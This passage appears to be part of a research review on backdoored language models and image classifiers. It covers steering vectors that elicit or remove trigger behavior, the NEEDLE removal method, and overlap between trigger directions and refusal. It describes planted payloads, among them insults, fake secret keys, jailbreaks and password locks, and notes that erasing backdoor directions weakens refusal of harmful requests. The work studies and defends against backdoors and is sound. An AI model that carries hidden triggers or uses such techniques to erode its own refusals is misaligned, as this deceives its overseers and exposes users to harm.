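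The continuations do little to settle the question, because the language classifier scores each one as a whole. In one published example, about checking a company's affairs remotely before a deal, the steered model completed the English sentence with "surmount" before switching to French, and it stayed on the subject. With the real trigger after the same passage, the continuation was in French from the first word. One pair of examples cannot show a general difference, but comparing the first few words of each continuation would be a stricter test than comparing its overall language.

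A better test would be to apply Kulumba and colleagues' language probes to the steered model. If the probes classified the activations at layers 17 to 26 as English, as they do with the real trigger, the added direction would probably be using the trigger's hidden path. If they classified the activations as French, the direction would more likely be activating the ordinary path.

Researchers could also ablate the same features during a normal translation request. If the model still translated into French but no longer responded to the trigger, the features would be specific to the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues used translation requests to select features, but ablated them only on triggered prompts.

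## How far the trigger direction overlaps with refusal and with other backdoors

A direction taken from a trigger may also control behavior unrelated to the backdoor. In the Gaperon models, the concern was ordinary French. In chat models, the concern is refusal, because a payload is often a refusal or an answer to a request that the model would normally refuse. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap between the trigger direction and refusal in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, using a difference-of-means vector. They built the vector for a backdoor removal method called NEEDLE and never added it to a clean prompt, so their results are only indirect evidence about elicitation.

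They trained six backdoored versions of each model, one for every combination of three payloads and two triggers. The payloads are the sentence "You are stupid!", a fixed refusal, and a line of code containing a fake secret key. The triggers are the word "BadMagic" inserted into the prompt and a line giving the current year.

### A vector built from responses

The researchers ran each backdoored model on 100 prompts with and without the trigger, let it answer, and averaged the residual stream over the tokens of the answers. If μ_t is the average for triggered prompts and μ_o the average for ordinary ones, then

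δ = μ_t − μ_o

b = δ − (μ_o·δ / |μ_o|²) μ_o

They then rescaled b to length 1. The second line removes the part of δ that points along the ordinary average. For example, suppose the ordinary average is (4, 0) and the triggered average is (5, 3). Then δ is (1, 3), and b is (0, 3) before rescaling. Projecting b out leaves the ordinary average at (4, 0), while projecting δ out would move it to (3.6, −1.2). The extra step therefore limits the effect of removal on clean prompts. It would be a drawback for elicitation, because adding any multiple of b to the ordinary average leaves the first coordinate at 4, so no coefficient reproduces the trigger's full average shift.

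The choice of response tokens matters more, because the triggered model is already writing the payload at those positions and the vector may reflect the payload more than the trigger. Kim and colleagues checked what the vectors contain with the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which output words a direction promotes. In Gemma, the vector for the insult promoted "stupid", "idiots" and "ignorant". The vector for the fake key promoted "KEY" and "PRIVATE", but also "Bad" and "MAGIC", which are pieces of the trigger. Most of the listed words relate to the payload. The vectors could also contain an abstract signal that the trigger is present, which doesn't correspond to any word.

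For the fixed refusal payload, the researchers built the vector differently, because the usual contrast would mostly have compared refusals with answers. They had the model answer each clean prompt, then ran it over that same answer twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered prompt, so any difference had to come from the trigger earlier in the context. In Qwen, the direction they removed still promoted "sorry" and "apologize". The trigger apparently keeps the model inclined to refuse even while it reads a helpful answer, so holding the text constant removes the refusal's wording from the input but not the model's preparation to refuse.

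The researchers also built the vector from other token positions for the insult with the "BadMagic" trigger, which initially worked on 100% of prompts in both models. The table gives the attack success rate after they removed each vector's direction from the weights.

| Tokens used to build the vector | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| All response tokens | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Last prompt token | 100% | 9.0% |
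| First response token | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Last prompt token and first response token | 100% | 30.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the backdoor is expressed across the whole response instead of at a single position. That fits the Gemma result, but in Qwen, the vector from the last prompt token, taken before the model had written any of the payload, removed most of the backdoor. This Qwen vector is the best candidate in their work for representing the trigger's effect before the payload begins. The Gemma result does not rule out a similar vector in that model, because a direction can be sufficient to start a payload without being necessary for it. Adding the prompt-token vectors from both models to clean prompts would show whether they can start the payload.

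### Removing the direction also weakens refusal

NEEDLE removes a backdoor by editing the matrices through which the attention modules and perceptrons in layers 12 to 34 write to the residual stream, so that they can no longer write along the direction b. The average attack success rate over the six backdoors fell from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen. The method also worked on models backdoored by full fine-tuning, so the single direction is not just a product of LoRA.

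When the researchers removed the insult's direction without protecting anything else, the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response rose by 14.01 percentage points in Gemma and 12.77 points in Qwen. The insult has nothing to do with harmful requests, but its direction overlaps with directions that the models use to refuse them.

To measure the overlap, Kim and colleagues compared pairs of refusals and compliant responses to harmful prompts. They took the average difference as the main refusal direction, then added the three directions along which the differences varied most from pair to pair. The table gives the cosine similarity between each backdoor vector and its projection onto the main refusal direction alone, and onto the space spanned by all four directions, averaged over the edited layers.

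| Payload | Main direction, Gemma | Main direction, Qwen | All four, Gemma | All four, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You are stupid!" | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Fake key in code | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Fixed refusal | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

In a stream with 2,500 coordinates, a random direction would typically have a similarity of about 0.04 with a four-dimensional space, so all the overlaps with the four directions are well above chance. Random directions are a lenient comparison, though, because real activations share many directions. The paper gives the high overlap as the reason for building the fixed-refusal vector from identical answers, so the last row may describe the usual contrast rather than the vector the researchers finally removed.

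The trigger direction for the insult may overlap with the refusal direction because an insult and a refusal both replace the answer the user asked for. The fake key appears inside an otherwise normal answer, and its trigger direction overlaps much less with refusal.

NEEDLE limits the side effect by keeping the modules' output unchanged along the four refusal directions. With this protection and a further correction, removing the insult raised harmful responses by 5.83 points in Gemma and 3.96 in Qwen. Protecting only the main direction in Gemma left the increase at 11.62 points, so most of the increase came through the other three directions.

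The protection leaves some of the backdoor in place when the payload is itself a refusal. The fixed refusal still appeared on up to 6.5% of triggered prompts in Gemma and 15.5% in Qwen, while the fake key disappeared completely in both models. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between what they need to remove and what they are trying to keep.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 100 triggered prompts with normal answers reduced the rate of the fixed refusal to 0.5%, but raised harmful responses by 12 to 19 points. Fine-tuning on the same prompts without the trigger raised harmful responses by only 2 to 8 points and mostly left the backdoor in place. Training the models not to refuse when the trigger is present seems to have weakened their other refusals as well.

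### Why a refusal is a poor test payload

If removing a backdoor direction weakens refusal, adding it may strengthen refusal. The model could then refuse a clean prompt because the vector activates its ordinary safety behavior, even if no internal state represents the trigger.

Kim and colleagues tested only the overlap with refusal. They added the main refusal direction to the models that had learned the insult while the models processed 128 harmful requests they had previously answered. The refusal rate rose from 1.6% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 0.8% to 38.3% in Qwen, compared with at most 9.4% for random directions of the same size. They did not add a backdoor vector in any experiment, so they did not measure an elicitation rate.

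Steering vectors unrelated to a backdoor can also change how often a model refuses. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, added difference-of-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness to six models. Depending on the trait, the success rate of simple jailbreak prompts rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. In five of the six models, the vector's similarity to the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in results on one test. Removing the part of each vector along the refusal direction reduced its effect on jailbreaks.

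This effect may not be limited to harmful requests. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), strengthening any of several refusal directions made models refuse harmless prompts more often. The directions produced similar refusal rates but different styles of refusal, which suggests that a refusal's wording could help identify how a vector causes it.

Even the exact trained sentence may not be enough to show that a vector activated the backdoor. When Kim and colleagues used an existing dataset to train the fixed refusal, the models adopted it as a general way of refusing and often gave it in reply to harmful prompts with no trigger. In such a model, a vector that makes a cooking question look dangerous could elicit that sentence word for word. This could also explain the 66% elicitation rate that Yu and colleagues reached with a fixed refusal in Llama-2, unless their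 model refused harmful requests in different words.

Kim and colleagues fixed the problem by adding harmful requests to the training data, with and without the trigger, and pairing them all with ordinary safe refusals. The trained sentence then appeared only after harmless requests with the trigger. Models trained on this data would allow a much better elicitation test. If adding the vector produced the trained sentence on harmless requests and the usual safe refusals on harmful ones, the steered model would match the triggered model on both. If it produced ordinary refusals on both, the vector would probably be acting through refusal.

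An experimenter could also remove the refusal directions from the vector before adding it. NEEDLE already computes the part of b outside the four refusal directions. But *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) reports that even five directions fail to capture refusal in general contexts, so some refusal signal could remain. The fake key would be a safer payload for this test, because its vector overlaps least with refusal and an unsteered model almost never writes that line.

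### Adding one backdoor's vector to another model

A trigger vector might also overlap with the vectors of other backdoors. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* by steering separate copies of Qwen3-8B that each had a different backdoor.

The researchers started with three backdoors: a jailbreak, a fixed sentence ("WE ARE WATCHING YOU") and a password lock, which makes the model refuse to answer unless the prompt contains the password. For each one, they ran the original and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and ranked SAE features by how much their average activity differed between the two models. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors. They then added each feature's direction to clean prompts, in these models and in four others they had not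 used to choose the features.

They also built a difference-of-means vector from the triggered and clean prompts of a single backdoor, apparently the jailbreak, and added it to clean prompts in the other models. For comparison, they computed a "defection" vector as in Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, but from 50 yes-or-no questions. The table shows how often each model produced its payload on clean prompts when steered with one of these two vectors or with one of two SAE features from the set of five, F3459 and F25828.

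| Backdoor in the steered model | Trigger vector | Defection vector | F3459 | F25828 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 89.9% | 41% | 58% | 2% |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 67.7% | 99% | 78% | 0% |
| Password lock | not reported | not reported | 100% | 3% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 99% | 51% | 1% | 98% |
| Refusal | 26% | 46% | 1% | 39% |
| Wrong sentiment label, fine-tuned | 61% | 100% | 89% | 71% |
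| Wrong sentiment label, edited weights | 20% | 100% | 10% | 13% |

For the password lock, the percentages show how often the model answered without the password.

If the jailbreak was the vector's source, the first row reports a direct test of a trigger steering vector in the model it came from. The rate is high, but as with Yu and colleagues' jailbreaks, a vector that only weakened refusal would also produce a high rate. The researchers don't report a rate for the same vector in the original Qwen3-8B. That comparison would show how much the backdoor contributes.

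The "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" result is harder to explain that way, because an ordinary model would almost never write that sentence. A vector from another backdoor, with a different trigger and payload, elicited it on 99% of clean prompts, so the sentence must have come from the steered model rather than the vector. The vector may carry a general signal to leave normal behavior, or the fine-tuned model may fall back on its trained sentence whenever something disturbs it enough. Mahmoud and colleagues report no tests with random vectors, but F3459 strongly affected several other models and elicited this sentence only 1% of the time, so not every disturbance is enough.

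Results with the defection vector suggest that the general signal is less tied to triggers. The vector comes from questions that contain no trigger, yet it elicited more of the payload than the trigger vector did in four of the six models where the researchers tested both. But the two 100% rates are for sentiment labels. Like Yu and colleagues' perfect score for changed labels, they could occur because the vector makes the model give the same label every time.

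Mahmoud and colleagues interpret their shared features as a switch into whatever mode an attacker has trained, but neither F3459 nor F25828 works as a general switch on clean prompts. Adding F3459 produced harmful compliance, unsafe advice and answers without the password, but almost no refusals. A direction that weakens refusal would explain these rates about as well. Adding F25828 had nearly the opposite effect, often producing the fixed sentence and sometimes refusals, but almost no harmful compliance.

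Subtracting F25828 supports the researchers' interpretation better than adding it does. On triggered prompts, subtraction lowered the attack success rate by 81% to 100% for the jailbreak, unsafe advice, fixed sentence and refusal payloads, including some that adding the feature almost never elicited. But interpreting this result also requires checking what the models wrote instead.

The method selects features by comparing a backdoored model with the original, so the features may reflect the shared fine-tuning procedure as well as the backdoors. The weaker results for the backdoor made by editing weights are consistent with this. A twin model trained with normal answers, as in Petrowitsch and colleagues' study, would show which features change without a backdoor.

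Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model to associate the year 2027 with Israeli dishes, and it generalized the association to unrelated questions. The five shared features had no reliable effect on this behavior. Only two features controlled it, both specific to Hebrew text and content about Israel.

### Removing one of eight backdoors

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, put eight backdoors into each of six base models from the Llama, Qwen and Gaperon families. The payloads were French, German, positive text, negative text, all capitals, all lowercase, "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE", each with its own trigger of three rare words. They then removed one backdoor at a time by training for 20 steps on text in which its trigger had no effect, and checked the other seven.

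In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one. Removing the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor left the French one almost unchanged. The two fixed-sentence backdoors were the least affected by the removal of other kinds of backdoor, and mostly remained. Training on ordinary text without triggers suppressed none of the backdoors, so simple forgetting cannot explain why removing one backdoor suppressed others.

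In the 8B Gaperon model, removing either the French or the German backdoor also removed the other. This fits the earlier finding that the best SAE features for detecting one of Gaperon's original triggers often detected the other. A shared signal for "one of these triggers is present" would explain both results.

To look for an explanation, the researchers measured how far each removal moved the activation of every attention head and perceptron on triggered text. A removal tended to suppress a second backdoor more when its distances were closer to those from that backdoor's own removal, with a rank correlation of 0.929 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.721 in the 8B Gaperon model. But two removals could move a head in opposite directions and still produce the same distance, so the correlation does not show that the backdoors share a steering direction.

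Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the removal training might also teach the model to ignore any sequence of three rare words. To check this, they trained a model in which ten owl emojis triggered positive text. Removing that backdoor still noticeably weakened the French one, but removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one. The shared form of the triggers therefore doesn't fully explain why removing one backdoor weakens another, at least when the emoji backdoor is the one removed.

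They changed weights and added no vectors, so the study does not show whether one trigger's direction can activate another backdoor. Their models would suit that test, however. Each model that Mahmoud and colleagues steered had only one backdoor, so a general signal could be enough to produce its payload. In a model with eight backdoors, a general signal would not determine which payload appears. If adding the French trigger's vector to clean text produced French, the vector would have to contain something specific to French as well as any shared signal. That specific part might only push the model toward ordinary French, so the experimenter would need to add the same vector to the model from before backdoor training. If the backdoored model instead produced a mixture of the eight payloads, that would suggest the vector mainly carries a signal common to the triggers.

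## Trained vectors that produce the payload without representing the trigger

The vectors in the earlier sections all came from activations that a model produced while processing text. A researcher who knows the payload can instead train a vector without using the trigger, by adjusting it until the model produces the payload on clean prompts. Researchers can use these vectors to test whether a vector that elicits the payload must re-create the state the trigger causes.

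In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues trained vectors to produce a backdoored model's payload, hoping that the vectors would reveal the trigger. This could help an auditor who can guess what the model would do, such as write vulnerable code, but not when. The researchers studied only triggers with a meaning, such as any mention of fruit, because a model is likely to compute something about fruit before producing the payload. With an arbitrary string, there may be less of this intermediate computation to find.

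### Training a vector toward a known payload

Qin and colleagues started from MELBO, a method that Mack and Turner published in 2024. MELBO adds a vector of fixed length at an early layer and adjusts it to change the activations at a later layer as much as possible. This doesn't require knowing the payload, and it had already elicited some planted backdoor behaviors. In the simplest of Qin and colleagues' models, however, this kind of search did not find vectors that worked consistently across prompts. This did not surprise them, since a large change in activations need not lead to the backdoored behavior.

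They therefore changed the objective to include the payload. Given m clean prompts x_i, each followed by the payload y, they looked for the vector δ that minimizes

(1/m) · sum over i of [−ln P(y | x_i, with δ added)] + (λ/2)·|δ|²

The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which approaches zero as the model's probability of writing the payload approaches one. The second term penalizes long vectors, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers added δ only at the tokens of the user's message.

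In another version, they built the vector from SAE features, as δ = v_1·d_1 + v_2·d_2 + …, and replaced the second term of the training loss with a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the v_j. This penalty pushes most of the v_j to zero, so the vector consists of a few features, each with an automatically generated description. To interpret a vector trained without this restriction, they looked for the features whose directions it most resembled. They also tried a shortcut, SAE-Attribution, which trains no vector. It calculates how a small push along each feature's direction would change the loss on clean prompts, then ranks the features.

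### Toy backdoors in which the vectors pointed to the trigger

The researchers fine-tuned three backdoors into versions of Llama 3.1 8B and tested each on 100 new clean prompts and 100 new triggered ones.

| Trigger | Payload | Payload rate, clean | Payload rate, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | "I won't answer because I don't like fruit." | 1% | 91% |
| Fruit and snow sports together | "Snow and fruit are like oil and water – they just don't mix." | 1% | 96% |
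| Astrology and prophetic language together | "You should not use pseudoscience to answer your questions." | 0% | 91% |

These rates describe the backdoors without steering. Qin and colleagues do not report elicitation rates for the trained vectors.

In the fruit model, every vector built from SAE features was related to fruit, berries or nuts. In the model whose trigger requires both fruit and snow sports, the first such vector had features for both subjects among its three strongest. The version without the SAE restriction mostly matched features for snow and skiing, with a fruit feature ranked ninth.

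The astrology backdoor was a blind test. Hua designed it and told Qin only the payload. After some tuning, Qin used the vector to narrow the search to eight candidate features. These included astrological signs and divine guidance, but also medical conditions and the word "usher". Qin then correctly identified the trigger by generating prompts that combined these subjects in different ways and checking which combinations produced the payload.

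Qin and colleagues regard these successes as weak evidence. Fine-tuning on a fixed sentence may create a mechanism that differs from a realistic backdoor's and is easier to find. The sentences also relate to their triggers, so a vector trained to make a model write "I don't like fruit" could contain fruit features simply because the sentence contains the word "fruit". SAE-Attribution still found fruit features when given only "I won't answer", which counts against this explanation, but Qin and colleagues report this check for just one method and one model. Training the same vectors on the models as they were before backdoor training would show how much the payload's wording contributes.

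It probably also helped that the researchers fine-tuned only the second half of each model, which they did so that SAEs made for the original Llama would still fit the earlier layers. Those layers still represent fruit, snow or astrology as the original model does, and the SAEs are likely to have features for these representations. Training a backdoor into every layer could create a separate trigger signal in the early layers, and an SAE made for the original model might have no feature for it.

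### Bananas and the moons of Mars

The researchers then tried two cases meant to be more realistic. For the first, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on invented documents reporting that people with peanut allergies can no longer safely eat bananas. The model learned to warn users who mention a peanut allergy, so the allergy is the trigger and the warning is the payload. They trained four vectors to make the model say "I can't advise you to eat bananas". The vectors pushed the model to write about the danger, but none had a peanut feature among its top features.

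The steered model wrote about peanut allergies even though the vectors seemed to contain nothing about peanuts. The fine-tuned weights connect bananas with peanuts, so later layers can presumably add the mention of a peanut allergy once the model has begun a warning about bananas. An output that mentions the trigger concept is therefore poor evidence that the vector represents that concept.

The second case used the ordinary Llama model, which has no backdoor. The researchers trained vectors that made it answer requests such as "Name two moons" with "Phobos and Deimos", the moons of Mars. Here the concept of Mars takes the place of the trigger, but no Mars feature appeared among the top ten for any of the four vectors. SAE-Attribution did rank a feature for Martian minerals in its top ten at one of three layers, alongside features for clothing and biblical characters. Attempts to recover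 Descartes from "I think, therefore I am" failed similarly.

These failures don't prove that the vectors lacked the trigger concept. The researchers fine-tuned all the layers of the banana model, so the original SAEs may fit it badly, and the automatic descriptions of features can be misleading. The researchers also hadn't checked whether steering with Mars features can produce "Phobos and Deimos" at all. If it can't, there is no reason to expect a successful vector to contain those features. Finding a peanut feature would not have been conclusive either, because some features in the Gaperon models detected a trigger without controlling the payload.

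The loss gives a reason to expect vectors that bypass the trigger. In the toy models, the real trigger produced the payload on 91% to 96% of prompts. A vector that exactly reproduced the trigger's effect would probably fail about as often as the trigger does, and optimization will favor any vector that forces the target sentence more reliably. The problem is worse when the model would not write the target sentence on its own. Qin and colleagues point out that the banana model might phrase its warning differently, in which case training favored vectors that produce wording the real trigger rarely produces.

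### Many directions to one payload

The two-coordinate example from the start shows how different two successful vectors can be. The payload appears whenever the first coordinate exceeds 3, and the trigger steering vector is (5, 0.5). The vector (5, −50) also elicits the payload on all three clean prompts, although it is at right angles to the trigger steering vector, because the two differ only in the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the payload. A penalty on vector length would exclude (5, −50), but in a real model it could not exclude a short vector that elicits the payload in another way, for instance by making the payload's first few words more likely.

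Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general version of this argument. For small steering strengths, the change in the model's output scores is approximately

a·J·v

where J is a matrix that describes how sensitive those scores are to each coordinate of the activation. If J·w = 0 for some vector w, then v and v + w have the same effect, and no test of the outputs can determine which one represents the behavior. The argument requires such a w to exist, which Venkatesh and Kurapath consider likely in large models.

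They also compared two ways of building vectors for traits such as formality and politeness: taking a difference of means, and taking the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the average trait scores of the steered outputs differed by at most about a quarter of a standard deviation. This is only weak evidence that dissimilar vectors can have the same effect, because the scores would also be similar if neither vector changed the outputs much. That is reasonable to suspect when the two vectors point in partly opposite directions.

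Different directions are not always interchangeable. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained three mutually orthogonal vectors to improve reasoning, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. Orthogonal vectors can also share part of their effect. Four of them can each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the same direction, so four successful orthogonal vectors do not necessarily work in four separate ways.

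Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison between a trained vector and an averaged one in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. They studied why a model fine-tuned on examples of an unnamed concept can later describe that concept. In one task, Gemma 3 12B had to treat a random six-letter name as a particular Python function, such as division by four. They trained one vector to add at the name's tokens. They built a second one from real text by averaging activations on ordinary mentions of the function and subtracting the activation on the six-letter name.

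In early layers, the averaged vector also worked well, but the trained vectors had very low cosine similarity with it. Training from different random starting points produced vectors that had little in common with one another. A researcher with only one trained vector could easily have mistaken it for the model's representation of the function.

### A constant vector with a conditional effect

Wang and colleagues also trained a vector to produce behavior that depends on the prompt. Gemma had to choose between a risky and a safe option, and the risky one was correct only if the prompt contained a trigger. The researchers left Gemma's weights unchanged and added the same vector at the last token before the answer, whether or not the trigger was present. Accuracy on new prompts of the same kind was about 100%.

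This vector replaces backdoor training, not the trigger. The original Gemma has no such backdoor. When steered, it makes the risky choice only if the trigger is in the prompt, even though the vector adds the same numbers to every prompt.

Wang and colleagues suggest an explanation based on attention. At the last token, an attention head turns the activation into a query. Each token in the prompt has a key, and the head attends more to tokens whose keys match the query. It then copies information, called values, from those tokens. Leaving aside rescaling, adding a vector x to the activation changes the score for token j by

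(W_Q·x) · k_j

where W_Q is the matrix that produces queries and k_j is the key of token j. The vector x is constant, but the keys depend on the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, one of which is the trigger, and the last token attends equally to all of them, so the trigger receives 1% of the attention. If adding x raises the trigger's attention score by 5 and leaves the other scores unchanged, the trigger's share becomes e⁵/(e⁵ + 99), or about 60%. On a clean prompt, no token has a matching key, so adding x has little effect. Wang and colleagues propose that the trigger's values happen to point toward risky choices, and that training finds a vector that makes the last token attend to them.

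The vector is added only at the last token, and earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so the vector doesn't change the trigger's keys and values. It could still interact with the trigger by changing how much the last token attends to it. Or some information about the trigger might reach the last token even without the vector, and the MLP layers there could combine that information with the vector.

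To test the role of attention, the researchers copied the last token's queries from an unsteered run into the steered run, in every layer from a chosen starting layer onward. They repeated this with different starting layers. When they restored the original queries in every layer, the trigger no longer produced the risky choice. This result favors the attention explanation, although the researchers call it preliminary. It shows that the changed queries are necessary for the trigger's effect, but not that they direct attention to the trigger's tokens or that the values there point toward risk.

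The conditional behavior also generalized poorly to questions about the model's own behavior. The steered model did worse than the original Gemma on a test of whether it could report having a backdoor when asked. LoRA fine-tuning failed too, so the problem may lie in the task rather than in the use of a single vector. The high accuracy on new prompts does rule out simple memorization.

Steering doesn't always work by changing attention queries. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used difference-of-means vectors to steer three chat models toward and away from refusal. Freezing all attention weights as they were without steering reduced steering performance by only 8.83% on average, while freezing the value vectors instead reduced it by 64%. The researchers added their vectors at every token and wanted the same effect on every prompt, which may not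 require attention to any particular token.

Wang and colleagues' result makes elicitation rates harder to interpret. Even if a trigger steering vector works as the trigger does, adding it to every prompt need not produce the payload every time. With a conditional payload such as Kim and colleagues' fake key, a rate of 50% on a mixture of coding and other questions could match the trigger's effect perfectly or poorly.

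Second, part of a trigger steering vector may work by directing attention to the trigger's tokens. A clean prompt has no such tokens, so adding that part would do nothing, even if removing it from a triggered prompt stopped the payload. Holding the attention weights fixed, as Cheng and colleagues did, would show how much a successful vector's effect depends on changing which prompt tokens the model attends to.

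### Comparing trained and averaged vectors

A vector averaged from real triggered prompts avoids part of the problem with trained vectors. Its coordinates aren't optimized to produce the payload, and it contains only changes that the trigger causes on average at that layer. If adding it elicits the payload, then some part of the trigger's average effect is sufficient to do so, though that part may not be the trigger state. Eliciting the payload with a trained vector doesn't support even that conclusion. Choosing the layer and coefficient with the highest elicitation rate reintroduces some optimization, though far less than adjusting thousands of coordinates.

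*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that adding a difference-of-means vector almost surely gives an activation that no prompt, with or without the trigger, produces exactly. Prompts form a countable set, while the activation space is continuous, so an averaged shift has essentially no chance of landing on an activation that a prompt produces. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each average, because with a single pair, adding the difference to the clean prompt's activation would recover the triggered activation exactly.

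Exact equality is a strict standard, however, and the theorem would apply even to a vector that differed from a real triggered activation by a millionth. Mishra and colleagues leave approximate closeness for future work. A trigger steering vector only needs to bring the activation close enough to a triggered one that later layers process both the same way.

The simplest check on a trained vector is its cosine similarity with the averaged vector at the same layer. Random directions in a real residual stream have a similarity near zero, so a value of 0.3 would be far above chance. A low value is harder to interpret, because dissimilar vectors can still act through largely the same connections between model components. In Cheng and colleagues' study, refusal vectors built by averaging and by two kinds of training had similarities of only 0.10 to 0.42, but their sets of important connections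 overlapped by roughly 90% or more. The connections identified for one vector also carried most of the effect of the others, while random sets twice as large carried less than 10%.

A better check would be to run the same clean prompt with the trained vector, the averaged vector and the real trigger, then measure how each shifts the activations at later layers relative to the unsteered run. The three shifts should agree near the output whenever all three produce the same sentence, so agreement there is weak evidence of a shared trigger state. Agreement in the middle layers, before the model starts preparing the payload, would be much stronger evidence. Steering a copy of the model saved before backdoor training to write the same sentence would show how much agreement the payload alone creates.

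This comparison would not require training new backdoors, because Qin and colleagues have released their models and the triggers are known. The banana model would be especially informative. If its trained vectors and a vector averaged from prompts about peanut allergies caused similar shifts in the middle layers, the SAE features probably missed a state they share. If the shifts were similar only near the output, the trained vectors probably produce the warning without representing the trigger.

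## Which layers and token positions carry the trigger signal

A trigger changes the activations differently at each layer, so a vector built at one layer may elicit the payload while a vector built by the same method at another layer fails. The most thorough layer-by-layer test was on image classifiers, not language models. Karayalçin et al. built a difference-of-means vector at every layer of several dozen backdoored vision transformers, then added each vector at the layer it came from.

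### Steering backdoored image classifiers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. It also has a classification token, [CLS], which gathers information from the patches through attention. The model chooses a category using only the final activation of [CLS], so this token plays much the same role as the last prompt token in a language model.

The researchers downloaded their main models from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers. Each has 12 layers and classifies images from one of three standard datasets. Whoever trained the models had added a trigger to 1%, 5% or 10% of the training images and relabeled those images as a single target category. There are seven kinds of trigger:

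- BadNet and TrojanNN place a fixed pattern in one part of the image.
- Blended mixes a fixed picture faintly into the whole image.
- WaNet warps the image slightly, and BPP reduces its range of colors.
- SSBA and InputAware generate a different pattern for each image.

The vector for layer l, r_l, is the difference between the model's activations on the same images with and without the trigger. One version uses only the [CLS] activation, and the other keeps a separate difference for every token. The researchers added these vectors to clean images' activations with a coefficient of 1 and counted how many images the model assigned to the target category. The table covers the 33 models whose triggers worked at least 90% of the time.

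| Dataset | Models | Attack success rate | Elicitation rate, [CLS] only | Elicitation rate, all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% |

These rates come from one layer per model. Karayalçin et al. chose the layer where steering improved most over the previous layer, counting both adding the vector to clean images and subtracting it from triggered ones. This method selects the layer where the vector starts to work, which may not be where it works best, so searching for the layer with the highest rate could have produced larger numbers.

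Removing the direction from the weights worked better than subtracting the vector at one layer. Subtracting the [CLS] vector restored the correct category for 21.3% of triggered images, and subtracting the all-token vector restored it for 53.8%. When the researchers edited the weights so that no layer could write along the direction, the model classified 64.7% of triggered images correctly, and the attack success rate fell to 6.7%. Accuracy on clean images dropped by less than one percentage point. The direction came from a single layer, so the trigger's effect must be partly shared across layers.

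### Fixed triggers and triggers that vary

For the fixed triggers (BadNet, TrojanNN and Blended), the all-token vector works best in the earliest layers. This is weaker evidence of an internal trigger state than it may seem. A vision transformer's first step is to multiply the pixels of each patch by a matrix W. If the trigger replaces a patch with the pattern p, the average shift at that token is W·(p − x̄), where x̄ is the average of the original patches. Adding this shift to a clean patch x gives

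W·x + W·(p − x̄) = W·(x + p − x̄)

This is what the model would compute for the trigger pattern overlaid with a remnant of the original image. Steering at this point is therefore close to pasting the trigger onto the image, and the model still has to detect the trigger.

Averaging works less well for triggers that vary with the image. Suppose WaNet's warp shifts the edge of an object by one pixel. A pixel there might become 40 units brighter in an image where the object is lighter than its background, and 40 units darker in an image where the object is darker. The average change is zero even though both images contain the trigger. If a later layer responds to the warping itself and one of its activations increases by 5 in both images, the average change is 5, and adding it reproduces the trigger's effect at that layer.

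The steering results fit this explanation. With WaNet, BPP and InputAware, adding a fixed vector at every token in the early layers elicited the target category less often than the real trigger did. Karayalçin et al. also tested BadNet and WaNet in two other transformer designs, where steering every token worked from the earliest layers for BadNet but only started working a few layers in for WaNet.

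The [CLS] vector generally has no effect in the early layers, whatever the trigger, because attention has not yet brought the signal to that token. Its elicitation rate then climbs sharply over two or three layers. For SSBA, the climb starts at layer 5 or 6 in all three datasets. It starts later for the fixed triggers, and in the additional BadNet tests the [CLS] vector worked only in the last few layers. According to the researchers, the timing differs because the subtler triggers leave traces that the model can detect in each patch separately, while a fixed pattern looks different in each patch it covers, so the model must use position to detect it.

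A second experiment helps identify the layer where the signal appears, without using the trigger. The researchers made adversarial images, which contain small pixel changes designed to make a classifier err, and compared the shift in each image's [CLS] activation with r_l. The table shows the average cosine similarity for the images classified into the target category, using CIFAR-100 models trained on data in which 10% of the images contained the trigger.

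| Trigger | Images | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 243 | −0.08 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| WaNet | 128 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| BPP | 1,327 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

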